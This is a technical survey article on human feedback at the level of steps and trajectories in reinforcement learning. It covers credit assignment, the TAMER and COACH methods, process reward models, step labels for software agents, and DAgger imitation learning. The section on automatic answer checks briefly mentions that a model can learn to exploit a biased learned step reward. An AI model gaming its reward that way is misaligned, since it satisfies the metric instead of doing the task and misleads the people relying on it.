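# Trajectory guidance and step-wise human correction in reinforcement learning and interactive generation

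## Trajectories, steps and the grain of human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it did, and is trained to repeat actions that led to high reward. Often the reward comes from a person who judges a finished attempt. A person can also step in earlier by marking one move as wrong, taking the controls for a moment, redirecting a path, or rewriting a sentence before the machine generates the rest of the text. Trajectory guidance and step-wise correction are names for this earlier, more detailed input. Researchers use it with robots, language models, image and video generators, and software agents (programs that carry out computer tasks for a user). A correction during an attempt provides more information than a judgment at the end, but it takes the person more effort.

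### The basic terms

*RL Token* describes a robot that Xu, Springenberg and colleagues trained at the robotics company Physical Intelligence to plug an Ethernet cable into a socket. Its cameras and other sensors supply an observation, and a neural network turns it into small movements of the arm and gripper, fifty per second. The policy is the rule for choosing an action from an observation. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, writes it as aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), meaning that the action at time t is drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends on the state s at that time. Strictly, the state is everything true of the world at that moment, and the observation is only the part the sensors detect. For example, a camera on the wrist may not show whether the plug is touching the rim of the socket.

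A trajectory is the record of one attempt, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). It is called a rollout if it comes from running the current policy and a demonstration if a person performs the whole task, for instance by remote control. These trajectories are short. At fifty timesteps per second, the median insertion in Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) took 228 timesteps (4.6 seconds) before reinforcement learning and 66 (1.3 seconds) after it, while human operators needed 146 (2.9 seconds).

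The reward here is as sparse as possible. A human supervisor records success or failure at the end of each attempt, and success earns 1 at the last timestep while everything else earns 0. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a trained classifier instead of a human to judge success on a range of assembly tasks, but the classifier still gives only one yes or no per attempt. The return is the sum of rewards over a trajectory. With a single reward of 1 or 0, the policy with the highest expected return is the one most likely to succeed. Both teams also discount rewards by a factor below 1 for each timestep of delay, so a quick success counts for more than a slow one.

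Training needs to know more than whether the attempt worked. The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the policy carries on as usual; ignoring the discount, it is the robot's chance of success from there. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the same forecast for the case where the robot first takes action a. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

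In an invented example, the plug is in front of the socket. The policy pushes straight three times in four and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. Otherwise it pushes at a tilt and succeeds in 10%. The value of the situation is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the straight push has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2 and the tilted push one of 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. These advantages are the same whether a particular attempt succeeds or fails, so an action can have a negative advantage in a successful attempt or a positive one in a failed attempt.

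A language model that writes out the solution to a maths problem produces a trajectory too. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, defines the state as the problem plus all the text so far and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward arrives at the end, when a checker compares the answer with the correct one. An easy school problem takes about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens on problems from a hard mathematics competition. Agents produce even longer trajectories. In one software engineering set-up that Zhang cites, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and between turns they received web pages, program output and error messages that nobody could fully predict.

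People cannot usefully grade a fiftieth of a second of arm movement or most single tokens, so for human feedback a step is the smallest unit that a person can judge or change in a given system. A step may be one line of a proof, one command from an agent, or about a second of a robot's motion. Interface design partly determines the step, since displaying a solution line by line makes each line a step.

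### What people can say, and about what

The most common feedback in training language models is a choice between two finished answers. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, consider this a very limited way to communicate compared with how people teach one another. They surveyed 141 papers and sorted the kinds of feedback they found along nine dimensions. Five of these matter most for corrections.

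Temporal granularity is how much behaviour the feedback applies to, which can be a single state or action, a segment, a whole attempt, or the agent's conduct in general. Intent is whether the person is evaluating (how good was that?), instructing (do this instead) or describing (a rule, a constraint or a goal). The table shows how granularity combines with what the person conveys, using the cable robot as an example.

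| What the person conveys | Whole trajectory | Segment | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score | "Failed" (outcome feedback) | "The approach was fine" | "That push was wrong" (a step label) |
| A comparison | This attempt beats the last one | This approach beats that one | A straight push beats a tilted one |
| A replacement action | The person plugs in the cable from start to finish (a demonstration) | The person steers for two seconds and hands back control (a takeover) | The person alters one movement |
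| An instruction | "Never force the plug" | "Line it up before pushing" | "Turn it clockwise now" |

A correction is any input that replaces or alters part of a trajectory the system has produced or was about to produce. Takeovers, altered movements and spoken instructions that change what the robot does next are all corrections, but a score alone is not.

Target relation distinguishes absolute feedback, which concerns one piece of behaviour, from relative feedback, which compares one piece with another. Metz and colleagues class demonstrations as absolute and corrections as relative, because a correction responds to something the system did and so implies that the new action is better than the old one. The new action need not be the best available, so a learning method that treats every correction as perfect behaviour overstates what the correction implies.

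Engagement describes who starts the exchange. Feedback is reactive when the system requests it and proactive when the person volunteers it. The usual corresponding terms for takeovers are agent-gated and human-gated. When feedback is proactive, the training procedure might treat an operator's failure to intervene as approval, but the operator may have been looking elsewhere.

The last of the five is the size of the choice set. A thumbs-up is one of two options, while a replacement movement is one of a practically unlimited number. A larger set lets a person convey more but also leaves more room for variation. Metz and colleagues expect feedback to be most consistent when people compare behaviour they have watched and far more variable when they give demonstrations from scratch, with corrections somewhere in between. They inferred this from the structure of the task and did not measure it.

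### Finding the faulty step

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a good or bad outcome. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes an espresso-making robot that struggles to fit the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into the machine. The insertion fails because the gripper picked up the portafilter at the wrong angle earlier, so penalising the insertion would not teach the robot how to grasp it.

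Suppose an attempt of 20 steps fails because of exactly one faulty step, and each step is equally likely to be at fault. Locating the fault then means resolving log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of uncertainty, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The verdict "failed" does not reduce this uncertainty, because it shows only that some step was faulty. A correct label on the faulty step ("step 13 is wrong") removes it entirely.

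Finding the faulty step still takes work. Learning that another step is sound only cuts the candidates from 20 to 19, a gain of less than a tenth of a bit. Someone who checks the steps in order will examine about ten on average before identifying the fault. Halving is quicker. The person checks whether the attempt was still sound after step 10, then keeps splitting the half that contains the fault, which takes four or five checks in total. This works only if the person can tell at the midpoint that the attempt has already gone wrong, which is easy with a wrong sum and hard with a grasp that looks normal.

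A correction locates the fault and also supplies a better action. If the robot had eight possible moves at step 13 and only one of the seven it did not try would have worked, naming that move adds another log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information. With outcome feedback alone, the robot would have to find the move by trial and error.

GRPO, a common method for training language models when only the final verdict is available, runs the same problem several times and compares the results. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) gives the formula: the advantage of attempt i is (Rᵢ − R̄)/(s + ε), where Rᵢ is its reward, R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two attempts in eight succeed, each success gets about +1.62 and each failure about −0.54. Every token the model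 wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so in the 20-step example, the 19 sound steps take the same penalty as the faulty one. Over many attempts this partly evens out, since sound steps also appear in successful attempts, where they receive positive credit. If all eight attempts fail, however, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A person who could point to the error would be most useful in that case.

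A machine can do some of the work of finding which step went wrong. Physical Intelligence trained a value function on the robot's experience and tracked changes in its predictions. An action followed by a drop in predicted value counts as bad, even if the visible failure comes much later. Another approach is to go back to a step, try an alternative, and see how often each version succeeds. According to Zhang, this comparison shows cause and effect only if both branches start from the same restored state and then run under the same rules. That is fairly easy to approximate for a self-contained text, but a robot that has bent the plug cannot go back. Zhang also shows that when the log omits something relevant about the world, it may be impossible to tell from the log even whether a step helped or hurt.

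Results differ on how much more data a model needs when feedback doesn't show which step went wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that training a verifier, a model that judges chains of reasoning, takes about n / ln n times as many examples with outcome feedback as with step labels, for a chain of n steps. That is 6.7 times as many at 20 steps, which agrees with the ratio measured in the same work, and 21.7 times as many at 100 steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to factors polynomial in the length of the trajectory, provided the data adequately cover the relevant situations and actions. The two results are compatible, because n / ln n grows more slowly than n and so fits inside a polynomial factor. Even so, a factor of 6.7 can turn a day of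 paid robot time into a week. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that step labels, when used to train a process reward model (a model that scores the intermediate steps of a solution), gave clearly better results on maths problems than outcome feedback.

However, counting bits can be misleading. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that outcome-based training provides roughly one bit per attempt, so a run on 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most 320,000 bits. The cable robot learned from far less. Its 15 minutes of practice data amount to 45,000 timesteps, or about 200 to 700 attempts at the median lengths above. The verdicts on those attempts supplied at most 700 bits, plus any corrections the operators chose to add. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, suggests that so few bits can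 be enough because they all concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text token by token does not. The essay adds that this works only if the starting model already succeeds some of the time.

That seems a good explanation of why outcome feedback works so well with a capable pretrained model. It is a weaker argument against step labels, because a judgment that step 13 is wrong is also about the task. The case for finer feedback is strongest when attempts take a lot of time or money, or when nearly all of them fail, and much weaker when a computer can check a million answers overnight.

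### The price of a finer grain

To label the outcome when a robot tries to plug in a cable, a supervisor only has to check whether the cable is in the socket. To correct the attempt, the supervisor must watch all of it, understand what is going wrong while there is still time to act, and know a better move. Physical Intelligence notes that corrections are limited by how well people recognise the right moment to intervene and how well they then perform the correction. People can manage obvious mistakes, but small losses of speed or precision are much harder to catch.

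Feedback on text depends less on timing and more on comprehension. If a token is about three-quarters of an English word, a 23,000-token solution takes over an hour to read, and the reader has to be able to follow competition mathematics, whereas checking the final answer takes seconds. Metz and colleagues argue that when a task needs specialist knowledge, few people can give feedback, so each answer from them should carry as much information as possible. That favours corrections over scores, even though corrections take more concentration.

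People also cannot help at all below a certain grain. After training, half of the cable robot's attempts were faster than any demonstration in its dataset, so no recorded human movement could have shown the robot how to move that quickly.

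## Human judgments of single steps

Scoring is the least demanding way for a person to comment on a single step. The person has to recognise good or bad behaviour, but does not need to know a better move or be able to perform it. For example, someone who cannot fly a helicopter can still see that one is flying badly. Scores are harder for the learning system to use, because it must work out which moment each score refers to and what the person was comparing the behaviour with.

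### Scoring a machine while it acts

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent gets no other reward. It fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the score the person would give to action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest predicted score.

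Most reinforcement learning methods add up future rewards, but TAMER uses only the trainer's next score. A trainer who sees a robot push a plug at a tilt can disapprove at once because she expects the push to fail. Her score accounts for long-term effects, so she has done the credit assignment herself. The remaining task is supervised learning, or fitting a function to labelled examples.

Trainers take time to react, which makes it harder to tell which step a score is for. One of the two test tasks was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had taken several more actions by the time a trainer pressed a key. TAMER uses a probability distribution for the delay to give each recent step a credit cₜ, the probability that the trainer meant the score for that step. For Mountain Car, Knox and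 Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a score arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

In the simplest version, Ĥ is a weighted sum w · f of features f that describe the state and the action. After a score h, the update is

f̄ = Σ cₜ fₜ

w ← w + α (h − w · f̄) f̄

Here f̄ is the credit-weighted average of the recent features, α is a small step size, and the bracketed term is the difference between the actual score and the predicted one. If the trainer gives no score, the weights don't change, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

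Nine people trained agents to play Tetris by scoring the agents' moves live. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other learning methods in the comparison cleared five or fewer. Some of those methods later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent any better.

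### Scores depend on what the person expects

TAMER works best if trainers always give the same action in the same state about the same score. Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. For the first two rounds, the dog was bad at the task for some participants, alright for others and good for the rest. Every participant then saw the same "alright" behaviour, a safe route with a detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good.

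The advantage behaves in the same way, because it measures an action against the policy's current average. In the invented cable example, a straight push succeeds 90% of the time and a tilted one 10%. If we add a slightly tilted push that succeeds half the time, its advantage is 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 when the robot always uses the full tilt, but 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 once the robot always pushes straight. The straight push then has an advantage of zero, so a trainer who scores by advantage no longer praises any of the three pushes.

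MacGlashan and colleagues built this into COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). The method puts the person's score f where a standard reinforcement learning update would have the advantage:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ represents the policy's parameters, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely. A positive score moves θ in that direction, and a negative score moves it the opposite way. If the scores match the true advantages on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change improves it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves a similar result for a variant of the method. Real trainers can only estimate the policy by watching it, so the guarantee holds only approximately for them.

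The real-time version also has to deal with delay and with scores that refer to more than one action. It keeps an eligibility trace e, a fading record of recent actions:

e ← λ e + ∇ log π(aₜ₋d | sₜ₋d)

θ ← θ + α f e

The method counts back d steps to allow for human reaction time, and λ sets how fast the record of past actions fades. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, with d = 6, or about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary scores of +1 and −1 they set λ to 0.95, which halves an action's weight in just under half a second. For a special score of +4 they set λ to 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to halve the weight, so the score rewarded a long run of behaviour at once.

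The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. In a case constructed to make TAMER fail, the researchers used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it drove off. The single reward was less than TAMER's model predicted, so the error was negative and the estimate for staying still fell below the estimate for moving. In COACH, a positive score always strengthens the action. The comparison had only one trainer, a co-author who knew how both methods worked, so the dog experiment is better evidence that people score relative to the learner's current behaviour.

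Relative scores go out of date. Praise from the first day of training may refer to an improvement over a policy that no longer exists, and reusing it later could reinforce an action that is now below average. By contrast, whether a line of algebra is valid does not depend on who wrote it or how good they usually are, so researchers can collect labels on reasoning in bulk, store them and use them to train other models.

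### Labelling lines of reasoning

Process supervision means training on labels for the steps of a solution rather than its final answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of process supervision and final-answer supervision for language models, using primary school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After cleaning, the data contained 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

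*Let's Verify Step by Step* repeated the comparison at OpenAI about six months later with far more labels and harder problems, taken from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Its dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Annotators labelled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step. They knew the final answer but did not see a worked solution, because one might have biased them towards a particular route. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. In a short early phase, they could also write a replacement when all of the model's suggested steps were wrong, but this was slow.

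The researchers mostly chose to label solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, because the model must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a simulation, this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling randomly chosen solutions.

A process reward model is a language model trained to predict these labels. Given the problem and the solution up to step t, it outputs pₜ, the probability that step t is correct. In PRM800K, the label is a single token after each step, and training makes the annotator's label more likely, just as ordinary training makes the next word more likely. An outcome reward model works the same way but predicts whether the final answer is right.

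To compare whole solutions, the step probabilities have to become one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplies them:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

The product of the step scores estimates the probability that every step is correct. It slightly favours short solutions, because ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82 and twenty give 0.67. The minimum avoids this by using only the score of the weakest step, but the results were similar, with 78.2% correct answers for the product and 77.6% for the minimum. Reward models for software agents often use the sum or the mean, according to *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026).

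The simplest use of such a score is reranking, also called best-of-N selection. The solver writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so the solver does not change. The scores can also be used to train the solver. Uesato and colleagues generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the highest-scoring one, continued from there, and then trained the solver to imitate the finished solutions.

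### When step labels beat outcome feedback

The two studies seem to disagree. When Uesato and colleagues reranked solutions, 14.1% of final answers were wrong with the process reward model and 14.8% with the outcome reward model, which is almost the same. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the process reward model was clearly better. On recent science and maths exam questions that the models could not have seen in training, it led to 72.9% correct answers, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

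| | Uesato and colleagues | *Let's Verify Step by Step* |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Primary school word problems | Competition maths |
| Solutions with step labels | 1,560 | About 75,000 |
| Solutions for the outcome reward model | 96 per problem | 100 per problem |
| Use of the scores | Reranking and training | Reranking only |
| Final answers | About equal | Better with step labels |

The number of labels explains much of this. *Let's Verify Step by Step* found that a small set of step labels does about as well as a large set of outcome labels, and that a larger set of step labels does better. Uesato and colleagues trained their outcome reward model on roughly 680,000 solutions to about 7,100 problems, over 400 times as many solutions as had step labels. A tie is therefore a good result for step labels, though the ratio overstates how good, because the process reward model started as a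 copy of the outcome reward model.

Step labels help most when nearly every attempt fails, while on easy problems outcome labels can provide much of the same benefit. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that spotting a false step is easier to learn than working out the answer. This result probably depends on the problems being arithmetic, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

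The large comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* was not fair because its two reward models learned from different solutions. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed, using their large process reward model instead of human annotators to label the steps. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Part of the gap came from errors in the outcome labels, because checking only the final answer gives credit to solutions that are right by luck. When the large reward model supplied outcome labels without that flaw, the gap shrank but did not close. Step-level detail therefore helps in itself, at least when the labels come from a consistent model rather than from many different people.

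The answer also depends on how success is measured. Uesato and colleagues measured how often a solution with the right final answer contained a wrong step. The rate was 19.8% after reinforcement learning on final answers alone and 11.4% after imitation of human-written solutions, although the two methods got almost the same share of final answers right. One model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right total. With reranking in both cases, training against the outcome reward model instead of the answer check cut the rate from 12.4% to 5.5%. The raters often disagreed, so these figures are rough, but the difference matters to anyone who needs to follow the reasoning, such as a student.

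*Let's Verify Step by Step* shows that training on step labels makes a model better at judging solutions. It tested only reranking, so whether step labels also make a model better at solving problems remains open.

### Marking errors in prose

A line of algebra can be marked right or wrong, but that isn't enough for a sentence, which can be true and still irrelevant. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark where an answer had a problem and what kind it was. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, uses separate reward models for irrelevant or repetitive parts of sentences, for false or unsupported sentences, and for answers that leave something out. The researchers chose these units of text because annotators rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error but agreed fairly well on whether a given sentence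 contained one.

During training, the language model receives this reward at token t:

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t = Tⱼᵏ] wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ))

Rₖ(x, y, j) is the score for error type k on segment j of answer y to question x, wₖ is the weight of that error type, and Tⱼᵏ is the last token of the segment. The model therefore receives each score as soon as the segment ends. The final term penalises the model for drifting from its original version π₀, which keeps the text fluent.

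The cleanest test of credit assignment aimed to reduce toxic language and used no new human labels. An existing classifier, trained on human ratings, scored either the whole text once at the end or each sentence by how much it changed the toxicity of the text so far. The sentence scores add up to the whole-text score, apart from a constant, so the two versions differed only in when they gave the reward. Measured toxicity was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one score at the end, and 0.081 after training with a score per sentence. This is strong evidence that credit assignment alone helps, even in texts of at most 48 tokens.

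The experiment with human labels is harder to interpret. The same annotators marked errors in some answers and chose between pairs of answers. Each task took about six minutes per question; the comparison took that long because annotators judged all six pairings of four answers. Human judges then compared the resulting models on 200 questions. They preferred the model trained on marked errors (Fine-Grained RLHF) on 61 questions and the model trained on pairwise choices on 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fine-Grained RLHF's lead on completeness, 39 wins to 19, is less likely to be due to chance.

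The method also changed two things at once by giving the model both the location and the type of each error. A reward model for completeness predicted human choices 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for one trained on overall preference. A narrower question seems to produce more consistent judgments, whatever the size of the step. Separate rewards also have to balance each other. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, answers grew by about three-quarters because the model copied long passages from its reference material.

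### Labels without annotators

PRM800K needed a large team of annotators, and researchers soon looked for substitutes, such as generating labels by rollouts. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that Math-Shepherd has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If most continuations succeed, the step gets a good label.

Such a label estimates the value function for this particular model, not the correctness of the step. A wrong sum can get a good label if the model is capable enough to correct it later, and a sound step can get a bad label if it leads down a difficult route. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that this labeling method is generally impractical for robots, which cannot restart at will.

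A stronger model can also substitute for human judges. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gave Gemini-3-Pro the problem and the correct answer, had it label each step, and trained a much smaller model on those labels. *SCI-PRM* (2026) also relies on automatic judgments, for scientific reasoning that involves tools.

A test called ProcessBench makes it possible to compare these sources. A model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, collected these scores out of 100:

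| Model that checks the steps | Source of its training labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | People | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, without extra training | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Final outcomes only | 85.2 |

Human labels did much better than rollouts with the same 7-billion-parameter model. A newer, smaller model with no training for the task then slightly outperformed the one trained on human labels, which suggests that progress in general reasoning has made labels collected in 2023 less valuable.

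TIPS, the method in the last row, comes from Fan, Cong and their co-authors. The model writes a critique of a solution, labels each step, and predicts whether the final outcome is right. It earns a reward only for the prediction about the outcome, yet its step labels improve too, after training on just 3,200 solutions. The explanation is a bound from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

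The left side is the information that the critique Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model's first reading R provides. The right side is the uncertainty about the outcome D after that first reading, minus a term that grows with the model's error rate Pₑ (up to an even chance of error), and minus the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if all the step labels were known. So if the outcome is hard to guess from the first reading, the model usually gets it right, and the steps largely determine it, then the critique must contain information about the steps. The 2022 outcome reward model that imitated step labels fits the same pattern.

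Automatic checks of final answers have also become a standard way to train the solvers themselves. DeepSeek-R1 showed in 2025 that reinforcement learning could achieve a lot with little more than such a check. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a learned step reward gives more detail than a trustworthy answer check, but it can be biased, and a model can learn to exploit it. Researchers therefore often combine the two, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a hybrid system.

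Step-level training can still help solvers, but recent gains in maths are small. Step-DPO trains a model to prefer a correct next step to an incorrect one after the same correct beginning. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) tested Step-DPO on seven models and found that it changed accuracy on GSM8K and MATH by between −0.1 and +1.4 percentage points. Further training to notice and repair wrong steps did better than Step-DPO alone in most cases. The case for paying people to label steps is therefore now weak for maths with checkable answers.

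### Judging the steps of software agents

The case is stronger for agents that use tools. Many of their tasks have no reliable automatic check, and an agent that has sent the wrong email or deleted a file cannot recover by trying another line of reasoning. But labelling is harder, because an agent often has to explore before it can make progress.

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent trajectories. The experts gave a step +1 if it was correct and useful, −1 if it was wrong or harmful, and 0 if it was reasonable but achieved little, such as opening a valid link that turned out to be dead. After a mistake, they also gave −1 to every step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated.

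Two experts labelled each trajectory, with help that included labels suggested by three language models, and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. When other annotators relabelled 100 trajectories without those suggestions, they matched the original labels 84.1% of the time. The researchers conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier, although some of the difference may be because the suggestions swayed the experts.

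Language models cannot yet fully replace those experts. The best of the 20 models tested matched 81.6% of the human labels but found the first error in only 65.8% of trajectories. The models generally rated steps too generously and had particular trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later. The share of good steps is a poor measure of an agent. The weakest of the five agents had a fairly high share because it gave up early on hard tasks, which left it less time to make mistakes.

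The researchers used language models to choose the best of eight attempts at research tasks that required web tools. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, step judgments worked best alongside outcome judgments. Choosing by outcome alone led to 56.6% correct answers, choosing by the share of good steps alone led to 54.7%, and filtering by outcome first and then by steps led to 64.2%. The percentages are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests that there were 53 tasks and that the improvement from 56.6% to 64.2% amounts to four of them. A weaker judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, did better with steps alone (47.2%) than with outcomes alone (37.7%) or both (43.4%).

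Most training methods for agents now score steps without people. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) describes a version of StepTool that compares each tool call with a reference solution, and AgentPRM, a reward model that rates both the promise of an action and the progress it makes. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), a language model picked out milestones, the steps at which an agent had made verifiable progress. TIPS, which needs only outcomes, raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking at finding an agent's first error from 43.7% to 49.1%. It helped less than in maths, which is consistent with the theory, since single steps decide the outcome less strictly in agent tasks. A modest number of human labels can still improve a model considerably. In AgentProcessBench, training a model on 800 of the labelled trajectories raised its agreement with the experts on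 the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%.

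## Taking over from the agent and imitating the correction

When a person takes over from the agent instead of scoring a step, the simplest way to learn from her is to train the policy to imitate what she did in the same situation. The policy can also imitate complete demonstrations, but training only on demonstrations leaves a weakness that takeovers can repair.

### Why demonstrations are not enough

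Behaviour cloning is the imitation of complete demonstrations. A person, known as the expert, performs the task a number of times, and supervised learning fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the observation. When the policy runs by itself, a small error moves the robot slightly off the expert's path, where the observations differ from those in the training data. The policy is less reliable there, so it is more likely to make another error and drift further away.

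In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to imitate a human expert in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track from which the kart can fall into space. Training on more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped from a distance, so the training data did not show what to do right next to an obstacle.

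Ross and colleagues also give a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in an attempt, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π, and π* is the expert's policy. If the learned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost can be as high as 100, the maximum for a 100-step attempt. Matching the expert 99% of the time therefore doesn't rule out the worst possible result in this case.

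An invented example shows where the square comes from. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the policy makes an error with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers, so every step from the first error onwards has a cost of 1. About 63% of attempts then contain an error, and the average total cost is about 37. If the policy instead recovered immediately, so that only the step with the error had a cost of 1, the average would be 100 × 0.01 = 1. When errors are rare, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the average cost if the policy never recovers, and doubles it if the policy recovers immediately.

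### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), asks the expert what to do in the situations that the learner actually reaches. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and supervised learning fits a first policy to the demonstrations.
2. The current policy attempts the task, and the system records every situation it reaches. In some versions the expert's action replaces the policy's at random steps, less often in each round, because early policies waste time in situations that a better policy would avoid.
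3. The expert labels each recorded situation with the action she would have taken.
4. The new labels join all the earlier data, and supervised learning fits the next policy to the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, the researchers keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In Super Tux Kart, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after fifteen.

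The bound for DAgger is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. To prove it, Ross and colleagues start with an attempt by the learner and hand one more step to the expert at a time, beginning with the last. Each change saves at most u times the probability that the two disagree at that step, and there are T changes. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1 plus the constant. If u = 5, the first term is 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole attempt, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for behaviour cloning.

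Comparing 100 with 1 overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε has a different meaning in the second bound. There it is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected over the rounds, including the difficult ones that early policies got into, so it may well be higher. The guarantee also assumes a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) training loss, which neural networks don't generally have, about uT rounds of training, and unlimited attempts per round.

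Later work has narrowed the theoretical gap between the two methods. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without additional assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that behaviour cloning can achieve linear growth when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. The policy must be trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability, and it must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. It must also share what it learns across time steps. Without that sharing, the growth is quadratic again, so the two results are compatible.

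Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, querying the expert gives no further advantage in general. They think it probably still helps in practice, for reasons that current theory describes poorly. One likely reason is that a policy often cannot represent the expert exactly, for example because the person sees things the robot's sensors miss.

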